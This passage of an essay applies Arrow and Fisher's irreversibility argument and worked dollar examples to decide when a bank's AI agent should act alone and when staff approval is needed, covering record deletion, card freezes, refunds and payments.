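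These objections all concern actions that are less reversible than they seem. Another objection is that failing to act can also do irreversible harm, such as when a thief is using a stolen card. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when no supervisor is available, which is sensible for a deletion but harmful for a card freeze.

A better approach is to compare how reversible the two choices are. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic argument for this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Development is permanent, but an area left alone can still be developed later, after people have learned more. Comparing average benefits as if both choices were final ignores the value of being able to decide later, so it makes immediate development look too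 attractive. This is true even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to deleting a dormant customer's record. Suppose deletion saves the bank $10 but carries a 4% chance that the customer will return and the missing record will cost the bank $200. Deleting the record now has an expected value of $10 − 0.04 × $200, or $2, which seems better than keeping it forever.

But suppose the bank will know in a month whether the customer is returning, and keeping the record until then costs $1. If it waits, it can delete the record in the 96% of cases where deletion is harmless. Waiting is worth 0.96 × $10 − $1, or $8.60.

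Now suppose staff could restore a deleted record for $5, though the bank would then lose the $10 saving. Deleting the record immediately would be worth 0.96 × $10 − 0.04 × $5, or $9.40, so the bank would have no reason to wait. This is a strong argument for letting agents act sooner when staff can undo the result, because the bank can still act on what it learns later.

Arrow and Fisher's argument sometimes favours acting. If a card is stolen, freezing it keeps the bank's options open because staff can lift the freeze, while waiting lets the thief take the money. Waiting is useful only if someone will learn something in the meantime. If nobody looks into whether the dormant customer is returning, waiting a month costs $1 and brings no benefit.

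### Who pays for caution

Strict review also harms people when reviewers wrongly reject good actions, which the calculations so far left out. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, people who saw a short description rejected about one in twelve harmless requests. If reviewers of fee refunds did the same, and each wrongly refused refund cost $60 in complaints and lost business, requiring approval would cost nearly $5 more per refund, over three times the expected loss from letting the agent issue refunds on its own.

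The same correction affects larger payments. Requiring approval for the $2,000 payments saved $3 each compared with letting the agent act alone. If reviewers reject one in twelve good payments, that saving disappears once a wrong rejection costs more than about $36. A late fee could easily exceed that, and a failed house purchase would cost far more.

Requiring approval for payments prevents fraud losses for the bank, but customers bear most of the harm from wrong rejections and delays. A bank that counts only its own costs will tend to review too many payments. It will also tend to review too few recommendations, because the customer bears the loss from bad advice and the bank saves $30 by not having staff check it. The bank has to count customers' losses to set either level of review properly.
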